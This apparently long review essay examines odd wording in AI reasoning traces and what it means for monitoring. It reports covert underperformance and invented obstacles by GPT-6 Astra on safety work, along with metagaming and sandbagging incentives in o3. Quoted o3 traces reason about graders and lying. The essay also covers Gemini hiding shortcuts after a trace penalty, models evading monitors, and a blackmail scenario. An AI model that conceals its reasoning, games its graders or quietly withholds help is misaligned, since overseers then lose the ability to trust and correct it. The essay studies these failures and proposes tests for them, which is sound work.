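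Loops of repeated words probably contribute little to a model's reasoning. nostalgebraist asked the released o3 to work out what a string of its own odd words meant. It tried counting letters and looking for synonyms, then began to repeat the words and wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times. It never connected its own looping with the phrase it was analysing. Schoen doesn't think a model's failure to explain such words shows that it can't use them in a trace, but agrees that the identical repeats are almost certainly useless.

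### Is drift what happens by default?

If reasoning traces drift by default, as Schoen holds, unusually clean English suggests that the developer put pressure on them, directly or by accident. Schoen finds clean traces more worrying than messy ones, because pressure to look acceptable may also teach a model to leave out its real reasons.

The strongest evidence that reasoning traces drift by default comes from R1-Zero and the o3 checkpoints. In both cases the training method is at least partly known, and the wording moved away from ordinary English before anyone tried to correct it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes a known countermeasure in Qwen3, whose training included two stages of fine-tuning on clean traces, one of them after reinforcement learning. A reader who saw only Qwen3's output could easily assume that its traces would have stayed readable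 without that fine-tuning.

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that legibility depends on the model's starting point and the details of its training, and that o3 is the outlier. nostalgebraist has read traces from many families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found none as strange as o3's, though some of these models are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, R1 wrote "Perhaps I misread the name" while o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted".

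*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* supports this side because its re-run removes much of the evidence that R1's traces were nearly as illegible as o3's. R1-Zero is also a harder case for Schoen than it first appears, because DeepSeek took few steps to keep it readable, yet nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more legible than o3's. If o3's level of strangeness were the default, R1-Zero should have come closer to it.

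Schoen replies that outsiders don't know how Google or xAI treated their models' traces, so Gemini and Grok count for neither side. That is a fair point, but it leaves Schoen's view open to the objection that it would fit any evidence. Nostalgebraist gives R1 as an example. Schoen first cited R1's illegible traces as support, then pointed to DeepSeek's countermeasures when the traces turned out to be mostly readable. The o3 finding makes the problem worse, because in the one well-documented case of pressure on traces, the pressure seems to have made them less legible.

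Schoen answers that this confuses two kinds of pressure. Fine-tuning on example traces may have caused o3's loops, while rewarding a model for traces that look good is known to teach concealment. The distinction is reasonable, but it means we can't predict clean English from "pressure on the trace" without knowing which kind of pressure it was.

Schoen complained that critics who hold the opposing view can explain away each illegible model by blaming a different fault in the set-up, and asked what evidence would change their minds.

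Anthropic's models now look like a less useful test than they first did. The company said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it had stopped directly rewarding the content of traces, but still began by fine-tuning on traces from earlier models. The newer models' traces remained readable, which nostalgebraist took as evidence that a good starting point is enough. It later emerged that Anthropic had accidentally passed traces to the grader in some training episodes of several recent models. Schoen quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who guessed that every Claude model had in effect had significant training on its traces. nostalgebraist doubted that a grader with no instructions about the traces would have made them clearer.

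nostalgebraist also said that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. Mythos 5 has since produced nearly unreadable passages in a few training environments. They were rare, and its typical traces may still be much clearer than o3's. But if Mythos 5 started from readable traces, as earlier Claude models did, that start didn't protect it everywhere.

The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Schoen claims only that words shift enough to make monitoring harder, not that models invent a new language. 1a3orn accepts that a model might give "watchers" a specialised meaning, but thinks this is far from a new language. The evidence supports Schoen on the narrower point, since wording drifted in several models when they were rewarded for their answers. It doesn't show that o3's vocabulary is typical, or that clean English is more than a weak sign of pressure.

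### The observation that would decide it

To settle the question, a developer would have to train a large model for a long time on problems it can't yet solve, reward only the answers, and keep the traces away from every grader. It would also need to publish the starting point and checkpoints along the way. Half of the runs could start from a model trained on readable traces and half from a base model without that training.

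If wording drifted in nearly all the runs, Schoen would be right that drift is the default. If the runs that started out readable stayed readable, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would be right that the starting point matters more. Repeating each run with different random choices would show whether a word like "marinade" comes from the base model or from chance during training.

Sullivan and Koller have done something close to this on a small scale. Every prompt included two worked examples, which gave the models a readable pattern to follow, but two of the three models drifted anyway. The results fit Schoen's view for new skills and the opposing view for skills a model already has. However, the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and none could write more than 256 tokens, about a twentieth of a 5,000-token trace.

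Models without inherited habits are becoming harder to find for a larger test. 1a3orn expects developers to keep alternating between fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning, so each new model will start with habits from the last. OpenAI's saved checkpoints from o3 probably contain much of the missing evidence, but interpreting them requires a record of what influenced the traces between checkpoints.

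## Faults that were present when the text looked harmless

As the word "watchers" spread in o3's traces, the model also began to reason about different things. Anyone who dismissed the word as loose filler, like "illusions", would have missed that change. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also found faults in models whose traces gave even less warning.

### How o3 came to reason about its graders

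The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For example, a player might have a character carry a torch into a cave only because the player has read that the monster inside fears fire. A model can be metagaming even if it guesses wrongly about its grader or never decides whether it is in a test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied this behaviour in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. They tested successive checkpoints on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and on hard engineering problems. A monitoring model flagged the traces that contained metagaming, and these became more common on both kinds of task as training continued.

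The researchers also counted the narrower case where o3 said it might be in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of traces on the alignment tests, although OpenAI had not trained the model on such tests. It stayed at zero on the engineering problems. If o3 had only picked up a habit of mentioning alignment tests, it would probably have mentioned them in its engineering work too.

o3 did not become significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked to. Training therefore seems to have changed how often the question came up more than how well o3 could answer it.

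Five tests received closer study. In one, o3 answers a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. In another, it has to record readings that exceed a limit, under instructions that push it hard towards a particular goal. In a third, it gets an impossible programming task, as a test of whether it will claim to have finished. The other two are a repeated trust game and a set of questions on which a high score has an unwelcome consequence.

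One survey trace contains "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", followed by a worry about a "hidden evaluation" that might compare the two sets of answers. In another, the model writes that it must choose its answers "to maximize final reward" and then refers to "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". The bracketed words are probably filler, but the sentence around them is about reward, and a reader who skipped the whole passage as gibberish would miss that.

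The change also went beyond words. o3 searched its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

### Why the important words were hard to find

OpenAI found striking words such as "overshadow" by comparing word frequencies with those in web text. That method can't detect a change in what a word refers to, so it would not have revealed that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" had come to refer to graders.

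To detect such a change, someone has to compare each use of the word with the task. A mention of "watchers" who might notice something is unremarkable in a task that describes security guards, but if the task involves only a spreadsheet, the watchers are probably people checking the model. This takes far longer than counting uses, and the reader first has to suspect the word.

Readers would have missed "aggregator" if they had dismissed all of o3's odd language and stopped reading, or if they had spent their time looking for a secret meaning in "disclaim", a word that mostly marks degenerate text.

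Names in a reasoning trace can also mislead readers. METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood Research. OpenAI is less sure this was a mistake, because o3 used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. GPT-5 may have meant only that somebody was testing its safety.

### Longer traces do not explain the rise

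Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, which makes any topic more likely to come up in a given trace. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of mentioning a grader in every thousand tokens. About 10% of its 5,000-token traces will mention one, compared with about 18% of its 10,000-token traces. The share nearly doubles even though the chance of a mention per thousand tokens hasn't changed.

In the log test, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the number of tokens per trace, and per message, stayed roughly constant, so longer traces can't explain the rise there. Length may still have contributed to the rise in tests where traces grew.

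### The reversed-incentive test

The question-and-answer test gives the strongest evidence that this reasoning had content. The prompt tells o3 that it is being evaluated. In the standard version, a score above a certain threshold will block o3's deployment, so a model seeking deployment would have a reason to underperform. In the reversed version, a score below the same threshold blocks deployment, so the same model would have a reason to do well.

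Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of reasoning about being evaluated. That reasoning increased significantly over training only in the standard version, where o3 had a reason to underperform.

Something in o3's reasoning was responding to the incentive, because the increase appeared in only one of the two versions. If training had only made o3 use words about tests more often, the increase should have appeared in both, since both prompts mention an evaluation. The same is true if the words were leftover tokens, whose frequency should not depend on which scores block deployment.

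The test doesn't show that o3 intended to underperform. In the reversed version, answering correctly also leads to deployment, so the model has nothing to weigh up. In the standard version, answering correctly conflicts with being deployed, and even an honest model might wonder why anyone would punish a good score. At the end of capabilities training, 23.5% of samples from the standard version contained metagaming, but o3 took a misaligned action in only 1.7%.

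### What the reasoning did to o3's behaviour

More metagaming did not reliably mean worse actions. In the survey test, o3's rate of misaligned actions started high and fluctuated during training, with no significant net change. In many other alignment tests, the rate also stayed high or rose.

Sometimes o3 followed instructions because it thought it might be watched. One task prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. o3 considered using it anyway, but obeyed after reasoning that someone could see it running the code. Obeying was right, but a model that obeys for this reason may disobey when it thinks nobody can see.

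The study found no reasoning trace in which o3 adopted the kind of villainous persona other researchers had seen in models trained on harmful examples. Further tests of o3's goals found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, and successful cheating in its training environments remained very rare.

The researchers tried to influence o3's misaligned actions by steering the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activations, to push it towards treating a situation as a test or as real use. The results were mixed, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They took this as a sign that "test or real use" is not the distinction o3 was making, which fits traces where it referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage.

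Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. The rate was 0.01% in internal coding conversations, and OpenAI confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. These rates can't be compared because they come from different models and count different units. Both are probably underestimates, because people reviewed only what an automated monitor had flagged, and the monitor could have missed words like "aggregator". The model didn't show awareness of where it was actually running in any of the confirmed cases.

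### Two explanations for a cleaner trace

The effects of safety training varied widely between tests. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, metagaming in the impossible programming task fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In the question-and-answer test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

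The apparent success in the log test may be real, but OpenAI describes two ways o3 could have produced the same numbers. It may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about graders while still thinking about them. A model could also get through safety training by adjusting its guess about what the grader wants, without adopting the values behind the training. OpenAI said in March that it was still working on ways to distinguish these possibilities.

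A similar problem is well known in simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, it behaved exactly like an agent that had learned to seek the coin.

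### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The traces looked cleaner afterward, with openly discussed shortcuts down 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

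A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 for a successful attempt and loses 0.5 if it mentions a shortcut in its trace. On a hard problem, honest work succeeds 30% of the time and a shortcut always succeeds. Honest work earns 0.3 on average, an open shortcut earns 0.5 and a silent one earns 1. The penalty makes open shortcuts less attractive, but the model still gets the highest reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the trace.

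The penalty also made a clean trace much weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in half of its attempts and never mentions one it didn't take. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, a trace that mentions none has about a 10% chance of concealing one. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is about 27%. Neither trace would contain anything odd, and a developer who tracked only open mentions would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

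Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the company's safety report for that model, which says Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It also quotes a trace in which Argon rejects a plan to hijack a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". The model made the right choice, but the trace shows metagaming in ordinary English, because the reason it gives is how the choice would look in a research paper.

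### The grader reasoning that Mythos 5 left out

Mythos 5 and o3 both reasoned about how someone would grade them. o3 wrote much of this reasoning down, partly in strange words, but Anthropic found Mythos 5's almost entirely in its activations. Mythos 5's dense style doesn't explain the difference, because the reasoning was absent from its text rather than compressed in it.

A reader who judged the two models only by the text of their reasoning traces would conclude that o3 had the problem and Mythos 5 didn't. Searching Mythos 5's traces for drifted terms would turn up almost nothing, even with a perfect list. The activations are also harder to use as evidence than text, because researchers have to infer what a pattern of numbers represents.

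OpenAI gives a reason why metagaming in particular might disappear from reasoning traces. A guess such as "a test probably checks only the output file" takes few steps, so a model may be able to make it without writing anything down. Traces could therefore remain a good guide to many other kinds of misbehaviour while showing little metagaming.

That makes the absence of "watchers" from newer models' traces hard to interpret. They might no longer reason about graders, they might do so in words nobody has noticed yet, or they might no longer write that reasoning down.

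### Failures that depended on the label

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff first noticed the problem on August 20, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, or reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

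Any one of the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra underperformed looks like ordinary incompetence. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that most of the traces contained no obvious decision to underperform and that its monitors did not flag them.

OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks from the same code. It changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden list used to score the work in the safety version, and 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

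An item was left undone 90% of the time under the safety label and 84% of the time under the other, a ratio of about 1.07. A single failure could not have revealed this pattern, which appears only when someone compares many matched tasks.

OpenAI then removed groups of samples to see which ones accounted for the gap:

| Samples included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
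| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

Explicit decisions to withhold help account for only 0.3 points, so a monitor looking for them would have missed nearly all of the problem. The last step removes almost 4 points, so brief ethical doubt was a much better clue. It is still a weak clue for a single trace, because a model can express doubt and do the work properly. The doubt also may not have caused the poor work, since both could result from something in the task that made the model wary.

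Similar behaviour occurred in daily use. Astra wrote in its trace that it would withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. In one case, which involved training a model to evade a monitor, Astra saw that fixing some code would help the experiment, but it chose not to offer the fix and didn't clearly say so. In another, a researcher asked for a dataset that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

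### Overcaution or sabotage?

OpenAI searched Astra's traces on a large scale and found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities, trying to influence deployment decisions or strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI considers overcaution the simplest explanation. This fits the finding that adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. It also fits the type of work, since safety researchers often ask a model to write attacks or train other models to misbehave.

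However, in most of the affected traces, Astra never stated a decision to do less, so it may not have stated a motive either. OpenAI accepts that it can't rule out unstated motives.

The evidence that training produced the behaviour is better. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training rated covertly reduced help above both an open refusal and a complete job, though OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was the cause. OpenAI also found a fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. Subtracting that dataset's effect from the finished model closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible.

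In the discussion that thezvi collected, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the phrase "sandbagging safety research" suggests a grand scheme, when the model is merely uncomfortable with some of the work. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. These positions are compatible. The discomfort may be benign, and some refusals would be reasonable, but a researcher who doesn't know that Astra held back may wrongly conclude that a method doesn't work.

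The case is also hard to classify as either a training fault or scheming. A model that silently withholds a fix is covertly pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, even if that goal is to avoid doing harm. But the evidence doesn't show a goal that lasted beyond the individual task.

### When graders read the traces by accident

Google's penalty acted on traces directly. A weaker form of the same pressure arises when a language model that grades attempts can see the reasoning as well as the result, because it may lower an attempt's score for something in the trace. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning while training several recent models. It discovered this by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such mistakes.

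Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case that accidentally grading reasoning traces did little harm. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. A similar accident at Anthropic exposed traces in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's error went unnoticed for a long time and that an earlier one had also affected Opus 4.6.

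OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence. First, graders that saw the traces agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see the traces agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Second, a score for how well a monitor can use the traces stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

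Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect. For example, if two graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't detect a 1% effect from seeing the trace.

In the reviewer's example, a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the 1.5% of attempts that the affected grader scores, or 15 attempts in a million, and the grader marks down only those. Over a long training run, the model might learn to leave out these mentions while writing everything else as before, and the monitoring score would not change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

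OpenAI had also tested how much of this pressure it takes to change a trace. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the measured properties did not change substantially. But those properties included how confident the reasoning sounded, and a rare admission might disappear faster, so the reviewer asked for experiments to test that. Frontier training runs are also so large that even a tiny fraction of one may exceed the training in most published studies of the problem.

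Suppression of this kind would leave no odd text for a reader to find. If the model took a damaging action, the trace would probably still show it planning that action, so the main loss would be early evidence of bad goals. The reviewer also thinks other causes could matter more than a small accident. Distillation can pass on an unreliable style, and training that rewards pleasant answers can change the reasoning that precedes them.

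### Astra's traces and its predecessor's

Deliberate tests also suggest that newer models' traces are a weaker guide to their behavior. OpenAI reports that Astra's traces are substantially less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and in some tests it misbehaved without the monitor noticing.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, not that it usually does. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and saw no sign of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor on the measured tests while its traces become less informative.

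The decline seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is even better at evading monitors in some tests. Both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

### Strangeness and fault are different variables

Odd text in a trace and a fault in training are separate things, and how closely they are linked depends on how the developer trained the model. In an earlier example, faulty runs produced odd text three times as often as sound ones, so a clean trace lowered the probability of a fault from 20% to 11%.

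Suppose the developer trains the model to write neatly without repairing the fault, so that only 5% of traces are odd whether the run was faulty or sound. A clean trace is then equally likely from either run, so the probability of a fault stays at 20%. If neatness training works better on faulty runs, because they had more odd text to correct, a fault could even be slightly more probable after a clean trace than after an odd one.

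So we can't assume that a likelihood ratio measured on o3 holds for Astra or Mythos 5. The ratio can also change within one model. The long runs of "disclaim" became more common between o3's last capabilities checkpoint and its release, while its metagaming in the log test almost vanished. A reader who judged o3 by how strange its text looked would have concluded that it was getting worse on that test, when its misaligned actions had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%.

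## Tests that separate the explanations

How strange a trace looks is a poor guide to the cause. Researchers learn more by changing the host, the trace, the prompt or the checkpoint and seeing what happens to the odd text. The explanations predict different results, but each test also has side effects that are easy to mistake for evidence for an explanation.

### Changing the host or the temperature

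The easiest test is to send the same prompts to another host and change nothing else. A serving artefact should disappear or change sharply, but the quirk should stay if its cause is in the model, as it is in all the other explanations. Most of the evidence that R1's traces were illegible disappeared under this test.

Two hosts can have the same fault, or offer different versions of a model under the same name, so it helps to compare accuracy too, as nostalgebraist did with R1. Outsiders can't run o3 on their own hardware because OpenAI has not released its weights.

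Lowering the temperature is easier to do but harder to interpret, because it also suppresses learned habits. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 10% chance of writing "disclaim" and a 90% chance of writing a sensible word. At 0.6, the chance of "disclaim" falls to about 2.5%. In the earlier example, the same change made random stray tokens more than 100,000 times rarer. So a quirk that becomes only a few times rarer could be a habit, while one that vanishes more likely comes from stray draws.

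### Cutting out the odd text

If odd text helps a model reach its answer, removing it should lower accuracy. We would expect that drop from removing shorthand or words with drifted meanings, but not from removing leftover tokens or serving artefacts.

Jose had a grading model score QwQ's reasoning traces for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace. Jose then cut each trace where the chunks began to score 6 or more, gave QwQ only the legible opening, and made it answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%.

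The abstract of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* instead gives a 53% fall in accuracy. This is consistent with a 36% rise in wrong answers if QwQ got about 40.4% of answers right with full traces and 19% with cut ones. Correct answers would then fall by 21.4 points, which is 53% of 40.4, and wrong answers would rise by the same amount, which is 36% of 59.6. This calculation assumes that every answer counted as either right or wrong.

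Jose's cut removed the illegible text and everything after it, so the result doesn't show that the illegible text was useful. A commenter imagined a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12 and writing "marinade" between the later steps. Cutting the trace before the first "marinade" removes the last two additions, so accuracy would fall even if the word did nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks put the cut closer to the first illegible words, but the cut still removes any readable reasoning that comes later.

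Jose found that when QwQ was allowed to continue from the cut, it often wrote at least as much reasoning as it had lost. Allowing this in the test would have defeated the purpose, because QwQ could have redone the missing steps.

A better control is to make a second cut in the same trace, at a readable passage. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes paired cuts of this kind for other features of traces. Both cuts come from one attempt at one problem, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Another option is to remove a passage and keep what follows. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports removing segments of equal size from the beginning, middle or end of a trace, for example the stretch from 45% to 55%. Removing an illegible segment, and separately a readable one of the same size from a similar position, would show which mattered more.

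The most precise version would delete only the nonsense words, but someone has to decide which words are nonsense. One of Jose's illegible passages contains "leading possibly to three product calculation", and the correct answer was three. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it only reported being confused. Schoen thinks deleting "Myself" or "Redwood" from o3's reasoning would be a mistake. Schoen's impression is that o3 often uses "Myself" for the character that writes its reasoning, and "ChatGPT" for the one that talks to the user. nostalgebraist is less sure that "Myself" has such a consistent meaning.

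Another test is to shuffle the odd words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained a model to reason in invented tokens instead of words, and the model's performance clearly fell when the tokens were shuffled. Shuffling "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" should also do harm if their order carries information, but make little difference if they are filler.

The results of cutting reasoning text are especially hard to interpret when a model works as an agent. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's past reasoning raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens reduced the total text the agent processed by 60.5%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. A small deletion can lead an agent to choose a different tool, which changes everything it sees and does afterwards.

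### Comparing many answers to one question

Jose also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each of 100 questions and checked whether responses with more legible traces were more often correct. The correlation, averaged over the questions, was 0.061 on a scale from −1 to 1. Legibility therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness.

This is compatible with the large effect of cutting, because the cutting test compares finished reasoning with unfinished reasoning, while the repeated samples compare finished traces with each other. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and QwQ writes the last four in plain English half of the time and in garbled form the other half. If both forms work equally well, legibility is unrelated to correctness, but cutting off the garbled part still removes four necessary steps. The same two results could occur if the garbled words were useless but readable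 steps were scattered among them.

The low correlation counts against the idea that QwQ had found a private language better than English, because its illegible traces would then have been right more often. But it doesn't show that the illegible text was useless. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, which could mean that legibility matters differently for different problems. However, with 100 samples, chance alone often produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction.

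Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not length. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, lbernick gave QwQ a complete trace, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its average on that question when it wrote its own reasoning. QwQ's less legible traces appeared to help, but the benefit disappeared once lbernick controlled for length. A long trace has room for more useful steps and more gibberish, so the two can increase together without either causing the other.

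### Resampling from the odd passage

Researchers can also have a model continue many times from the same point in a trace, as Du and colleagues did with the geometry problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method to study blackmail. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations from every sentence.

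A deleted idea often came back a few sentences later, so the researchers looked for continuations where it never returned. They then calculated the importance of a sentence as

importance = Σ P(a | idea absent) · ln [P(a | idea absent) / P(a | sentence present)]

where the sum covers the possible outcomes a, such as blackmail or a polite appeal. The result is zero if the outcomes are equally likely either way. Sentences about self-preservation scored only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more.

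Even a sinister sentence in plain English can therefore have little to do with what a model does. A researcher could test a quirk in the same way, by resampling from just before it and comparing the continuations that contain it with those that don't. If the quirk is only leftover tokens, its presence should make almost no difference. But the continuations might also differ in other ways, since a model that doesn't write "disclaim" in a given continuation may also not have got stuck there.

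Resampling can reveal effects that editing by hand misses, so the text may still matter even if a handwritten edit changes nothing. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effects were mostly close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

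### Rewriting the trace in plain English

A rewrite is supposed to keep the content of a trace and change only its wording. The model should do equally well with the longer version if the odd text is shorthand or leftover tokens, but worse if it is a hidden code, because the rewriter would destroy the code without noticing. Words whose meanings have drifted are a difficult case, since a rewriter that turns "watchers" into "security guards" changes the reasoning.

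Rewriting a trace can lower accuracy even when the trace contains nothing odd. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to ordinary traces from nine models, including QwQ. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors or random text. It removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote next. QwQ's traces became about 44% shorter.

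If a model does worse after someone rewrites its odd trace, the rewrite may have left out doubts that the original expressed. Rewriting some of the model's readable traces with the same instructions would show how much of the loss to expect from rewriting alone.

The researchers also inserted random characters into a reasoning step until the characters made up a third of it. QwQ usually still reached the right answer, and its traces grew by only about 6%. QwQ could already solve these problems, so it might do less well on harder ones. Still, a correct answer after gibberish is not evidence that the gibberish helped.

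In *do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Fabien Roger made rewritten text less unfamiliar to a model by training on it. Roger had an older Claude model rewrite 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fine-tuned one copy of the newer model's base version on the originals and another on the rewritten traces. The two copies had almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the original wording contained little or no hidden reasoning.

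Roger also estimated how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. If rewriting had broken only a fifth of any hidden code, the full code would have added five times the measured gap to accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for reasoning as a whole.

The fine-tuning was worthwhile because, in an exploratory test without it, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, before any rewriting. Roger also fine-tuned a smaller model on traces with words deleted at random. Deleting 5% of the words still lowered its accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more, which is another reason to be careful with the cutting test.

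Roger also fine-tuned the smaller model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did poorly. The extra tokens therefore didn't help much just by giving it more time to compute, which is one suggested use for o3's loops. But o3 had far more training in which to learn to use tokens this way.

Claude's traces were readable to begin with, so the experiment provides a method for testing odd text but no evidence about it. Roger predicted with 90% confidence that removing the illegible content from traces like QwQ's and then fine-tuning on them would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss if the traces were as illegible as o3's usually are. Neither has run this second experiment. Roger also warns that rewriting a trace would not remove information encoded in the choice of ideas rather than in the wording.

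### Putting the odd words in a prompt

The pseudonymous researcher faul_sname asked o3 to invent a sudoku and scattered some of o3's own odd words, such as "marinade" and "vantage", through the request. o3 didn't comment on them, but when faul_sname used words like "glitch" and "quantum" instead, o3 called them a stylistic choice. faul_sname tentatively suggested that o3's odd words work as padding, pushing its activations in some simple direction without having a meaning.

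faul_sname later noticed a problem with this idea. In one of the tests for scheming, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". Pure padding would not need such a fixed order, although a learned verbal habit might have one.

Another participant tried the "glitch" prompt and found that o3 mentioned only wanting a "glitchy feel", perhaps because a puzzle can have a glitch theme more easily than a "disclaim" theme. The participant then replaced the odd words with near-synonyms, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", and o3 mentioned them briefly and inaccurately. Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, so it could have discussed the words without users knowing. A fair test would use many prompts and many sets of random words, matched for rarity.

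Schoen objected to nostalgebraist's attempts to have o3 explain its odd words, and the same objection applies here. o3 reads user messages in one channel and reasons in another, and Schoen sees no reason in principle why its reaction to a word in one should show whether it can use that word in the other. The best counterexample is o3's looping in the middle of its own analysis, where both uses of the words were in the same channel. Even so, the prompt test is probably the weakest, because models learn to ignore many kinds of stray text in web pages and pasted documents.

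### Reversing the incentive

Concealment should depend on what a model stands to gain or lose, and reasoning about graders may too, but shorthand, leftover tokens and serving artefacts should not. Researchers can test this by keeping a prompt almost unchanged and reversing which outcome benefits the model. In a question-and-answer test of this kind, o3 reasoned more about evaluation over the course of training only when it had a reason to underperform. Researchers could also compare how often a single odd word appears under each version of a prompt.

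Reversing the incentive can change other things too. If only one version presents a dilemma, the model's reasoning may be longer and more difficult in that version, and odd text tends to increase with both length and difficulty. A third version could keep the dilemma but remove the model's stake, for example by making a high score cancel someone else's project. If the odd word were just as common in that version, it would probably have more to do with dilemmas than with self-interest.

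Researchers can also vary oversight by telling the model in half of the runs that nobody will read its reasoning. If the odd text is a disguise, it should be more common when the model expects a reader. But the model may not believe the prompt, as o3's worry about a hidden evaluation in OpenAI's survey test suggests.

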